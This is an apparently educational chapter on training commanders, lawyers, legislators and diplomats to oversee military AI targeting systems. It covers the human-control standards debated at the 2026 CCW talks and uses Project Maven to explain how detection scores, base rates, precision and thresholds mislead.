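# Teaching Military AI to Non-Specialists: What Meaningful Oversight Requires

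## The systems in use and what oversight of them means

Military artificial intelligence (AI) includes software that picks out vehicles in drone video, ranks people as possible targets, drafts intelligence summaries, predicts when an engine will fail and steers a missile through the last seconds of its flight. Most of these programs extract patterns from large numbers of examples and apply them to new cases, rather than following rules that an engineer wrote one by one. As a result, even the developers cannot tell how such a program will behave just by reading its code.

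The people accountable for these systems rarely built them. A commander approves a strike, a military lawyer advises on it, a legislator votes on funding, a diplomat negotiates limits and a procurement official signs the contract. In the following chapters, "non-specialists" means those of them without technical training in AI. Oversight means their ability to understand, question, change or stop the use of a system, before, during or after use. How hard oversight is depends a good deal on which stage of an attack the software is used in.

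### One target, from detection to assessment

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a truck under some trees, twenty kilometres behind a front line. Armed forces divide the work differently and often repeat or merge steps, but a strike that a headquarters plans in advance goes roughly as follows.

The first step is to find the truck. Satellites, drones and radars collect far more data than analysts can watch, so software sifts it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, describes one such product, MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir. It merges satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data and, Palantir claims, alerts users when the data meet conditions they have set.

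The next step is to identify the truck, which could be a missile launcher or a farm vehicle. Recognition software compares the image with patterns it has extracted from past images and returns a label, usually with a score. An analyst may look for supporting evidence in intercepted radio traffic, which software can also process first. The company Primer markets a program that isolates Russian speech, translates it into English and condenses the translation into bullet points, so the analyst may be reading a summary and translation both produced by software.

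If the truck still looks like a launcher, it becomes a target nomination, a person, object or place that software or an analyst puts forward as a possible target. Lawyers and planners check the nomination. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises it. The check includes a collateral-damage estimate, a forecast of the harm a given weapon would do to civilians and their property at a given place and time. Even when people do the whole check by hand, the estimate depends on the earlier identification and on data about who is nearby, and software may have supplied both.

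A commander then approves or refuses the strike. A pilot may guide the weapon all the way to the target, or the weapon may complete the attack on its own. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a "last mile" module that it says keeps a drone on target after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. Afterwards someone assesses what the strike hit, and developers want to use AI for this too. If the recognition software that labelled the truck a launcher also classifies the wreck, it can repeat its mistake and appear to confirm that the target was a launcher.

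By the time the commander sees the truck and makes the formal decision, earlier steps in this sequence have determined how it is labeled, how certain that label looks, and which alternatives the commander no longer sees. To question the strike, the commander must be able to question those steps.

### Three kinds of system

Wood and colleagues argue against debating military AI as one thing. They draw on defence analyst Paul Scharre's remark that AI is more like electricity than the railway, because it enables many applications and one can sensibly approve or condemn only a particular application. Their survey covers uses from targeting to maintenance and office work. Three kinds of system matter most for the use of force.

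Recognition software labels what a sensor has picked up. The main worry is error, and the likely errors differ by product. Clearview AI, which says it holds ten billion images of faces, has offered its face-matching system to Ukraine. The obvious danger is false matches, which may affect some ethnic groups more than others. Primer's audio program could flag a harmless local expression as suspect if its developers had too few examples of the dialect.

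A decision-support system sorts information or recommends targets or plans to a person who formally decides. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used. According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender combines calling patterns, messaging data, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person, and flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. They note that most of what is public comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings, tunnels and other objects. Companies now advertise language models for writing briefings and draft reports, and MetaConstellation lets users ask questions in plain English.

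Accuracy matters in these systems too, but they also raise the problem of how they influence the person who decides. Wood and colleagues point to framing effects, the well-documented tendency of people to choose differently when the same options are presented differently. Someone who opens a ranked list of names is likely to ask which name comes first, but the list does not prompt them to ask whether the man at the top is a combatant at all.

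An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons have existed for decades, including Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar emissions. Anews points out that some autonomous weapons don't rely on AI and some military drones aren't autonomous. For weapons with narrow autonomy, Wood and colleagues think most of the worries come down to reliability and predictability. Their example is the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile, whose recognition algorithm was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 frames. At 24 to 60 frames a second, that is between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video, which they doubt is enough. But the running time is weak evidence that the missile is unreliable, because carefully chosen still images can cover far more variety than a few hours of film, as Wood and colleagues partly concede. Only test results would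 show how often the missile picks the wrong object.

Broader autonomy makes oversight difficult in other ways. The German firm Helsing has had its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter, with a human aboard to supervise, against a second Gripen flown by a pilot. Several air forces want AI-flown aircraft to operate under a human pilot's direction. As one pilot directs more of them, the pilot has more to follow, and it becomes more tempting to treat the pilot as the slow part of the system. Someone overseeing a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate among themselves, must also know what an armed drone does when it loses contact with the others.

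These divisions are useful but not strict, since an alert from an intelligence platform can lead directly to a strike. Wood and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an intelligence system and a target-nominating system can make the same mistakes at the same rate, with only the severity of the consequences differing. They also set aside the circumstances of use, which they say usually matter more than the system itself in deciding whether a use is permissible. Once overseers know what kind of system is involved, they therefore need to find out what happens to its output.

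### In, on and out of the loop

People commonly describe the human role in relation to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody supervises the system or can intervene after activation.

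The labels record where a person stands in the sequence, so an overseer can learn little from them about how good the decision was. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every destructive action that follows from Gospel's output, which puts a human in the loop. An officer who studied each building for an hour would fit that description, and so would one who clicked through a queue of them with no way to check the underlying data. The second officer would be highly prone to automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants.

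An anti-ship missile may choose its own target within a group of vessels. Before launch, its crew may spend a day identifying an enemy formation, confirming that no merchant ships are near, and restricting where the missile can search. Every human is out of the loop after launch, but the crew may have given the attack more thought than anyone gave to any of the approved buildings.

The label that fits a weapon can also change in flight. The drone with the "last mile" module has a human in the loop until the jamming starts and may have none afterwards, so a contract or parliamentary answer that gives the whole weapon one label hides this change. Outsiders often cannot verify the label, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack. It is more informative to ask who decided, what that person knew about the target and the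 system, how long they had, and whether their refusal would have stopped the attack.

### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

Governments and campaigners have tried to put this missing quality into a standard, and two formulas dominate.

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep real and informed control over the use of force. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), civil society groups and many governments want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that operate without such control or that target people, and requires meaningful human control over all others. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of meaningful human control, which makes education part of the standard. Human Rights Watch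 (2026) has stressed oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack complies with the law.

Critics usually complain that "meaningful control" is vague. No agreed text defines how much understanding, how much time or how small a search area makes control meaningful, so a procurement official cannot write "meaningful" into a specification and test for it. Supporters reasonably reply that the law of war already relies on words such as "feasible" and "disproportionate", which lawyers have given content by arguing over cases. But that took time and many cases, and there are few public cases about autonomous weapons.

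The United States instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Under this standard, the human role may vary with the system and its use. A ship's defence against incoming missiles has only seconds to react, so people have to exercise judgment earlier, when they design the system, test it and order it switched on. Nobody needs to approve each shot. This flexibility is the standard's strength, but critics call it permissive because the state that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate, and could accept a very small human role.

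The choice of noun matters less than one might expect. In September 2026 Russia told a meeting in Geneva that human control is an important element in compliance with humanitarian law, and that each state should decide its specific forms and methods. The United Nations published the statement in a machine-made transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia uses the campaigners' word, "control", but leaves states at least as much discretion as the American formula does.

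The states in those talks had just agreed on compromise wording that left much of the content open. They belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and their group of governmental experts had spent three years on a text about autonomous weapons. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The report the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 uses "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another transcript, Turkey stated that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct human control. The American delegation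 praised the paragraphs as a critical advance, while Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply judgment and control in practice.

### The rules after the November 2026 conference

The experts did narrow down which weapons they were discussing. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the agreed description shortly before its adoption, in a session that the United Nations transcribed. It depends on what a system is *capable* of doing, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. A drone that a pilot normally flies, but that can select and attack a target on its own when jammed, would therefore seem to count. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that military personnel have themselves determined, such as a formation they have identified, from a category within which the system chooses the target. On that reading, a missile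 appears to fall outside the description when sent against one known formation, but inside it when sent to look for any warship of a certain class.

The report then went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The Convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

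The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate. States agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". The expert group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reported. The new mandate goes a little further than the previous one, which let the group formulate only ["elements of an instrument"](#) without prejudging what kind of instrument.

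The earlier formula dated from 2023 (United Nations, 2025). Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had tried and failed to replace it with a mandate to negotiate. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A month before, 163 states had voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations. Five voted against it (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea), and nine, including China, abstained.

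Supporters of a treaty argue that a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike, or when and where, will struggle to apply existing law, and that it will be less clear who is responsible for unlawful deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, adds that widespread deployment would entrench the weapons before any rules exist. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, ICRC (2026) proposes allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature. This would exclude, for example, a civilian house that fighters have occupied.

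Russia answers that humanitarian law already applies in full, that it has heard no convincing case for further restrictions, and that these weapons can reduce the harm of war. Turkey does not want the experts' work to become the basis of a binding instrument. India, more cautiously, warns against stigmatising the technology. The United States asked in September for a multi-year mandate, more meeting days and voluntary exchanges on national practice.

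Both camps accept that humanitarian law applies, but they disagree about whether its general rules are specific enough for these weapons. The supporters have the stronger argument on that point. Russia offered no evidence in its September statement that the weapons reduce harm, and the experts' report left out matters that a general rule does not settle. France listed several: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission parameters, the technical content of testing, and accountability in practice. The opponents' strength is that they include the states that build the weapons, and a treaty without those states would mainly bind countries that do not build them. Until at least 2028, an official judging one of these systems will work from existing humanitarian law and national policy.

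## Deciding who must be taught and for which decision

It is better to plan a course on military AI around the decisions its learners will face than around topics such as machine learning, its military uses and its risks. People need to know different things about the same software, and someone could pass an exam on how machine learning works without knowing what their own decision requires. The analyst who sees the program label the truck under the trees a missile launcher needs to know which farm vehicles it tends to confuse with launchers. The official who bought the program needed to know where the supplier had tested it. A legislator may never see an image from the drone, but may have to decide whether the army should report such mistakes to parliament.

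The table lists the main groups. In a small force one officer may belong to two of them.

| Learner | What they decide | When | What they must be able to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators and analysts | Whether to accept a label, alert or ranking and pass it on as a target nomination | During operations, in seconds to hours | Whether the output fits the other evidence, and whether the system is working in conditions it can handle |
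| Commanders | Whether to approve an attack or activate a weapon, and within what limits of place and time | Minutes to days before an attack, and again if the situation changes | Which parts of the case came from software, and what else the weapon might strike |
| Legal advisers | Whether to advise that a weapon, or a particular attack, is lawful | Before the weapon enters service, after major changes to it, and before attacks | Whether the evidence shows that the weapon can be used within the law, and whether an update calls for a new review |
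| Procurement and test officials | What to require, buy, accept or send back | Months or years before use, and at each update | Whether the tests match the planned use and support the supplier's claims |
| Legislators and their staff | What to fund, permit or prohibit, and which reports to demand | During budgets, bills and inquiries | Whether an assurance of human control describes anything a committee could check |
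| Diplomats | Which wording to propose, accept or refuse | During negotiations | Which real systems a phrase covers and which it leaves out |

Legal advisers may have to assess the same system twice. The first time may be in a weapons review, a state's legal examination of a new weapon or method of warfare, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of parties to the protocol. A year later, the system may have new software and a commander may want to use it that night. The review relies mainly on test evidence, while the later advice depends on what the system did with one target. In the United States, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the services' senior lawyers to provide enough qualified uniformed counsel to commanders who plan operations, according to a summary by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2025). But a lawyer could be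 well qualified in the law of war without knowing how software nominates a target.

Legislators rarely consider a single target, but they help to decide what everyone else has to record. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme to report, track and analyse AI incidents in the Defense Department, and someone on its staff has to judge what should count as an incident. Suppose an analyst notices that the targeting software has labelled a tractor a launcher, and deletes the nomination. Nobody is harmed, so a definition limited to actual damage would exclude the error, even though the same error may get past the next analyst. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons among the notable provisions of the 2026 act. To understand a waiver, a staff member has to know what the waived requirement was meant to prevent.

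### Two objectives a trainer can test

To teach from the table, a trainer has to turn each row into tasks that an examiner can watch a learner pass or fail. An examiner can't observe whether a learner "understands the importance of testing", so that wording is unsuitable.

One objective for procurement and test officials might be to judge whether a test report covers the planned place and season of use. Suppose a report describes tests on 2,000 images of vehicles, all filmed over dry farmland between June and August, and the army wants the software for a forested border in January. To pass, a learner must say that the report does not cover this use and name some of what is missing, such as snow, low winter light and tree cover. A better answer adds what to ask for, perhaps winter trials, with a ban on winter use until the results are in. The examiner should include some reports that do cover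 the planned use. Otherwise a learner could get full marks by objecting to every report, and an official who did that at work would reject suitable software.

One objective for commanders might be to take a target nomination and, within ten minutes, say which pieces of evidence are independent of each other and what to check before approving it. The file on the truck might contain a label from the recognition software with a score of 0.91, a machine-generated summary of intercepted radio traffic that mentions a launcher, and an analyst's note that two sources confirm the identification. The note cites only the label and the summary, so it adds no new evidence. The summary counts as a separate source because a different program produced it from different data, though that program may have mistranslated a word. A learner who counts three sources fails, and so does one who rejects the case just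 because software was involved. A learner who passes identifies two sources, notices that software processed both, and asks a linguist to listen to the recording. The objective includes a time limit because a commander who could sort out the evidence in an afternoon may not manage it during an operation.

### What official texts require

Governments have written training into their policies, mostly without saying which decisions it should prepare people for. The most widely endorsed commitment is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding text that the United States developed in 2023. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, counted 54 endorsing states. One of the declaration's ten measures is that states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, well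 enough to understand its capabilities and limitations, make judgments that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias.

The word "approve" brings in commanders and officials who never use the system themselves. But the text sets no standard for how much understanding is sufficient, and it leaves out legislators, diplomats and any lawyer who advises without approving. Other measures depend on knowledge that someone would have to teach. For example, senior officials should oversee high-consequence systems effectively, and defence personnel should be able to audit the methods and data behind them.

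Canada and Portugal lead a group of states that is working out what three of the measures, including the one on training, mean in practice. Another of the three calls for "appropriate care", which West points out is not a standard in humanitarian law or international criminal law. She reads it as requiring conscious decisions about a system in its context, informed by how the system functions, the person's training on it, the target and its surroundings, and the law. Her reading is more useful to a course designer than the phrase alone, because an examiner can ask about each of those things.

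The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, separates what staff *must* do from what they *should* do, which is only recommended. Managers must train and supervise all staff until they are competent. Project teams must identify the groups that deal with a system and work out how much each needs to understand. But the Ministry only recommends analysing what competence each AI-related job requires, and in November 2024 it had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles. A manager could therefore be required to train staff to a standard that nobody had written. The Ministry concedes in a cover note that the directive is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state".

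JSP 936 is more useful than the Declaration on trust. It treats training as critical both for users and for those who decide whether to employ a system, and calls for them to learn how far to trust it in different conditions. The training must include unusual cases that strain the team and force it to fall back on other ways of working. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. The Declaration mentions only automation bias, and a course that warned of nothing else might produce algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting a machine's output even when it is reliable enough to accept.

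JSP 936 also helps a trainer find the learners, because it ties the level of approval to a system's ethical risk rating. Critical and severe risks go to the Ministry's second permanent under-secretary, or exceptionally to ministers, while moderate and minor ones stay within the organisation concerned. The rating is supposed to reflect the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. If a project team lists "an operator checks every output" as a safeguard, the rating may fall, and the decision may then go to someone more junior. Whoever accepts the rating has to judge whether an operator could really do that. According to UK Defence Journal's report on the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), each major organisation in the Ministry now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. These officers would be good candidates for a lesson on judging whether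 such safeguards are realistic.

Congress required an AI education strategy, and the US Department of Defense (2020) responded with one that called for targeted training across its entire workforce. The strategy groups people by role, according to whether they lead, drive, create, embed, facilitate or employ AI. Senior leaders are in the first category, end users are in the last, and the people who acquire, build and install AI are in between. These categories help a personnel office plan, but they are too broad to design a lesson around. For example, a general who approves strikes and an official who sets research policy both "lead", but they have few decisions in common. The strategy leaves out legislators because the Department was planning for its own staff.

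It is hard to say how much force the 2020 strategy still has. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center issued it, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has since taken over the Center's functions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In July 2026 CDAO still listed the strategy as a resource, alongside questions to help organisations work out which AI skills their teams need. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that need AI skills, and made three recommendations. As of September 2025 the Department had partly met the one on making its plans consistent, and the two on defining and identifying the workforce were still open.

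The number of people who "employ" AI is growing fast. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, set out to give its three million civilian and military personnel direct access to AI models. Two newer training measures have purposes other than oversight and would not teach a commander to question a nomination. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce* describes a plan to recruit, train and keep AI professionals. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) summarises a section of the 2026 defence act that adds AI to the cybersecurity training of service members and civilian employees.

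### How deep the technical teaching should go

People who agree that overseers need training still disagree about how technical it should be. Some think overseers can leave the technical side to advisers, since ministers approve reactors without being physicists and an officer on a two-year posting can hardly keep up with software that changes every few months. The UK Ministry of Defence partly supports this view. It accepts that not everyone needs to know every aspect of a system, and it expects senior leaders to manage ethical risk with advice from suitably qualified and experienced people. It also acknowledges that even designers who understand a system deeply may be unable to explain how it reached an individual decision, and it relies on testing instead. In those cases, a week of lectures on network architecture wouldn't enable an officer to explain the decision either.

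The other camp replies that overseers who know nothing of the subject cannot choose an adviser, ask a useful question or decide between two advisers who disagree. It too can cite JSP 936, since the Ministry wants the people who decide on a system's use to understand its behaviour and limitations themselves. West argues that commanders bear legal liability for the AI systems they deploy and therefore need predictable systems, training and discipline. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) in Germany wrote its AI handbook to give NATO's military leaders and commanders their own clear understanding of AI.

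The staffing evidence favours the second camp. Relying on advisers works only if a good one is available and the overseer can recognise one. GAO found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI specialists, and the British directive appeared before the Ministry had any profiles for checking claims of expertise. The person who knows a system best may also work for the company that sells it. The comparison with reactors makes the first camp's case look stronger than it is, because nuclear power has an established regulator, with its own specialists, between the minister and the builder, and military AI has nothing as settled.

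None of this shows how much knowledge is enough. JSP 936's reference list includes policy papers, strategies and technical standards, but no study of whether approvers make better decisions after more technical teaching. For now, whoever writes a syllabus has to decide its depth by judging what the job requires.

If the first camp is right, most teaching time should go to using advice well. Learners would practise spotting decisions that need a specialist, finding out who pays that specialist, asking precise questions and recording the reasons for the final decision. The examiner might give them a proposal and ask whom they would consult and about what. If the second camp is right, more time should go to how systems make errors, what test results cover and how a system's settings change what it reports. The examiner might stage a briefing in which two advisers, one employed by the supplier,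 interpret the same test report differently, and ask the learner what question would settle the disagreement.

The second camp is right that every group in the table needs at least enough technical knowledge to notice when an adviser has not answered the question. Above that minimum, the time people have to make a decision is a better guide to how much they should be taught than their seniority. A commander with ten minutes must already know what a detection score means, while a legislator with three weeks and a research staff can look it up. Neither needs to learn to write code, but the commander's course should go further into the failures of the particular system in use, even though the legislator's vote may affect many more systems.

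## Teaching how target-recognition software makes errors

The file on the truck under the trees labeled it "missile launcher", with a score of 0.91. The real chance that the truck is a launcher could be far lower than 91%, even though people naturally read the score that way. A commander who does not know roughly how the software produces its scores has no way of telling whether it is.

### From the sensor to the list

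Project Maven is a good teaching case because journalists have described most of its steps. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 to search drone video for objects, and it has since grown into a targeting platform called Maven Smart System.

The process starts with sensor data, such as a video frame or a satellite image. Each image is a grid of pixels, and nobody can recover what the camera did not record. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who has written a history of Maven, said that telling a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket can depend on three pixels.

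Next, people label the images by marking each object and choosing its name from a fixed list. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. The encyclopaedia article *Project Maven* puts the whole collection at 4 million or more.

Developers then train the software, which is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. They feed in an image, compare the output with the human label, and use a standard procedure to adjust each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the mismatch. They repeat this until the outputs mostly match the labels. If most of the launchers in the training images were standing on mud, the trained software may identify launchers partly by the mud.

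The software gives each object it detects in a new image a score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone has set a threshold, and only objects that score above it appear on the user's list or map. Maven's interface outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. If a display draws the same yellow box around a vehicle that scored 0.99 and one that barely passed, the user cannot tell a strong match from a weak one.

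OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite pictures, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The soldiers made one visible decision, after other people had already chosen the images, the labels and the threshold.

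### Why a score of 0.91 need not mean a 91% chance

Training pushes scores towards the labels, but it does not guarantee that the scores match real frequencies. Testers check this by collecting all the vehicles that scored around 0.9 and counting how many were launchers. The result might be nine in ten or six in ten. Until someone has done that count, it is safer to treat the scores as a ranking, in which a vehicle that scores 0.91 is a better match than one that scores 0.60.

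Even a score that passed this check can mislead in a place where launchers are rarer than they were in the test. Suppose that half the vehicles in the test were launchers, and that of every 100 vehicles scoring 0.91, 91 were launchers and 9 were something else. The army then uses the same software in a district where only one vehicle in 100 is a launcher. For every launcher, there are now 99 other vehicles instead of one. So for every 91 launchers that score 0.91, 9 × 99 = 891 other vehicles will get the same score. The chance that a vehicle with that score is a launcher is now 91 in 982, or about 9%.

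Unfamiliar objects cause a different problem. Many recognition programs can only assign labels from a fixed list. If a type of crane appeared in none of the training images, the program will still score it against those labels, and "launcher" may score highest because no other label fits better. The user cannot tell from the score that the crane is unlike anything the software has processed before.

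### Counting the errors

A trainer can teach the standard measures with one example and no algebra. Suppose the software examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 99 (1%) of the other 9,900 vehicles.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

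Each measure divides one part of the table by another:

- Accuracy = everything sorted correctly ÷ everything examined = (90 + 9,801) ÷ 10,000 = 98.9%
- Precision = real launchers flagged ÷ everything flagged = 90 ÷ 189 = 48%
- Recall = real launchers flagged ÷ all real launchers = 90 ÷ 100 = 90%
- Base rate = all real launchers ÷ everything examined = 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1%

A supplier could truthfully advertise this software as 98.9% accurate, although more than half of the vehicles it flags are not launchers. Accuracy is high because nearly all the vehicles are ordinary ones, and most of those are easy to rule out. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on the same vehicles. Learners tend to remember that comparison, which quickly shows that accuracy is nearly useless when targets are rare.

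Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is a fact about the place and not about the software. Anyone who knows the recall and the false-flag rate (here 1%) can work it out:

Precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [(recall × base rate) + (false-flag rate × (1 − base rate))]

If target-recognition software finds 90% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles, the share of its flags that are right depends on how common launchers are. Near an enemy missile base, 1,000 of 10,000 vehicles might be launchers. The software would find 900 of them and wrongly flag 90 other vehicles, so 91% of its flags would be right. In a quiet rural district, only 10 of 10,000 vehicles might be launchers. The software would find 9 and wrongly flag about 100 other vehicles, so only 8% of its flags would be right. A unit that came to trust the software near the base could keep trusting it in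 the rural district.

### The threshold is a command decision

With a higher threshold, the software reports only its strongest matches. If recall falls to 70% and the false-flag rate to 0.1%, the software produces about 80 flags, of which about 10 are wrong, so precision rises to 88%. But it now misses 30 launchers instead of 10.

The right setting depends on what happens to the flags. Going from the strict threshold to the loose one finds 20 more launchers and adds about 89 false flags, or between four and five for each extra launcher. If launchers are firing on a city and there are enough analysts to examine every flag properly, the loose setting makes sense, because a false flag takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. If the flags go to crews who have moments to act in a populated area, a false flag may get the people in the vehicle killed. In that case, even a flag from the strict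 setting, where one in eight is wrong, would not justify an attack without further checks, because the law still requires feasible precautions.

These are judgments about missions, people and acceptable harm, and they belong to the commander. An engineer should supply the table of options, because a commander cannot guess how recall will change when the threshold moves. But an engineer who picks the setting with the best overall test score has also made a judgment about harm, perhaps without noticing. An Inside Story review of Manson's book similarly argues that the settings of AI-supported weapons result from the choices of human designers and users.

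American planners already seem to think about acceptable error in this way. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that people expect to accept more risk in a Pacific sea battle than on land, and certainly more than in a city. She had heard the argument that commercial ships would have had time to leave, so an algorithm would be good enough if it could detect that something was there. This is an argument about base rates. If the civilians have gone, most of what remains is hostile, and precision rises without any improvement in the software. The argument fails if some civilians are still there, for instance because a fishing boat has engine trouble or its crew never heard the warning. Whoever approves the setting needs to know how anyone will check that the area is clear.

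A threshold chosen for one use of a tool may also be wrong for a later one. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) points out that Maven began as a video-analysis tool and that operators later adapted it for targeting, so a legal review of the original use might not cover the new one. A loose threshold suits a tool used to decide where analysts should look, but it becomes dangerous if people start treating each flag as a nearly finished target nomination. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts that one officer told Manson of approving Maven's conclusions in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." A threshold chosen on the assumption that people would check each flag carefully is wrong for approvals made at that speed.

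### What the labels leave out

In the example so far, everyone knows which vehicles are launchers. In practice, developers and testers know only what the labels record, which is limited to what a labeler could see and had a category for.

An early Maven model shows how much the choice of categories matters. According to Manson on Democracy Now!, Microsoft found it too hard to train a model on finer distinctions and settled on two classes, "people" and "vehicles". The programme had hoped to tell men, women and children apart, but a model with these two classes could not do that, however well it scored on tests of "people". Manson stressed that this early case does not represent today's algorithms, but any list of labels omits some distinctions.

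Target-recognition software can label an object correctly and still contribute to civilian deaths. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, a man named Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On this account the software made no recognition error, but detecting a vehicle did not establish who was in it or whether US forces could lawfully attack them.

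"Combatant" is harder to label than "vehicle" because it is a legal status, which cannot be seen in an image. Labellers have to use a proxy, something observable that stands in for that status, such as a rifle or a uniform. In many places, farmers and shop guards carry rifles too. Systems that rank people by their phone records, as Lavender reportedly does, depend on proxies even more. Labelling a "military vehicle" also requires judgement, for example about a civilian pickup that fighters have borrowed, or an army ambulance, which belongs to the military but is protected by law. If a labelling team counts ambulances as military vehicles and the lawyers do not, the test will score every ambulance the software flags as a correct identification, even though attacking one could be a war crime.

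A high test score may show only that the software agrees with the people who labelled the images. If they made a systematic mistake, the software will probably reproduce it, and a test that uses the same team's labels will not reveal it. Even simple counts have this weakness. The satellite company Maxar (2020) had about half a dozen people count the cars in one square kilometre of an image, took the median, and described its algorithm's count of 1,267 as "in the ballpark". The median was itself an estimate, even though cars are among the easier objects to label in a satellite image. Military targets can be harder to label because an enemy may hide them or build decoys.

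A useful exercise is to give learners ten photographs and ask them to label the military vehicles without consulting each other. The trainer should include a few hard cases, such as a burnt-out tank or a police truck. When the answers differ, the class can discuss whose answers the software should be trained to match, and who should decide.

### When several feeds repeat one source

Commanders rarely rely on one label alone, but another source adds evidence only if it is based on a separate observation, however reassuring its agreement seems. This applies to the analyst's note in the truck's file and to each data feed in Maven Smart System. Manson estimates that the system takes in about 179 feeds, and Breaking Defense (2025) lists satellite intelligence, readiness reports from friendly units and social media posts among them.

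In the launcher example, a second sensor with the same recall and false-flag rate makes identification much more reliable if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Both sensors will flag 81 of the 100 launchers. The second will also flag about one of the 99 vehicles that the first wrongly flagged, so 81 of the 82 vehicles with two flags are launchers. But if the second feed is a report somebody wrote after seeing the first sensor's flags, and it repeats all 189 of them, the commander's screen will still show two sources in agreement, even though 99 of the flags are wrong.

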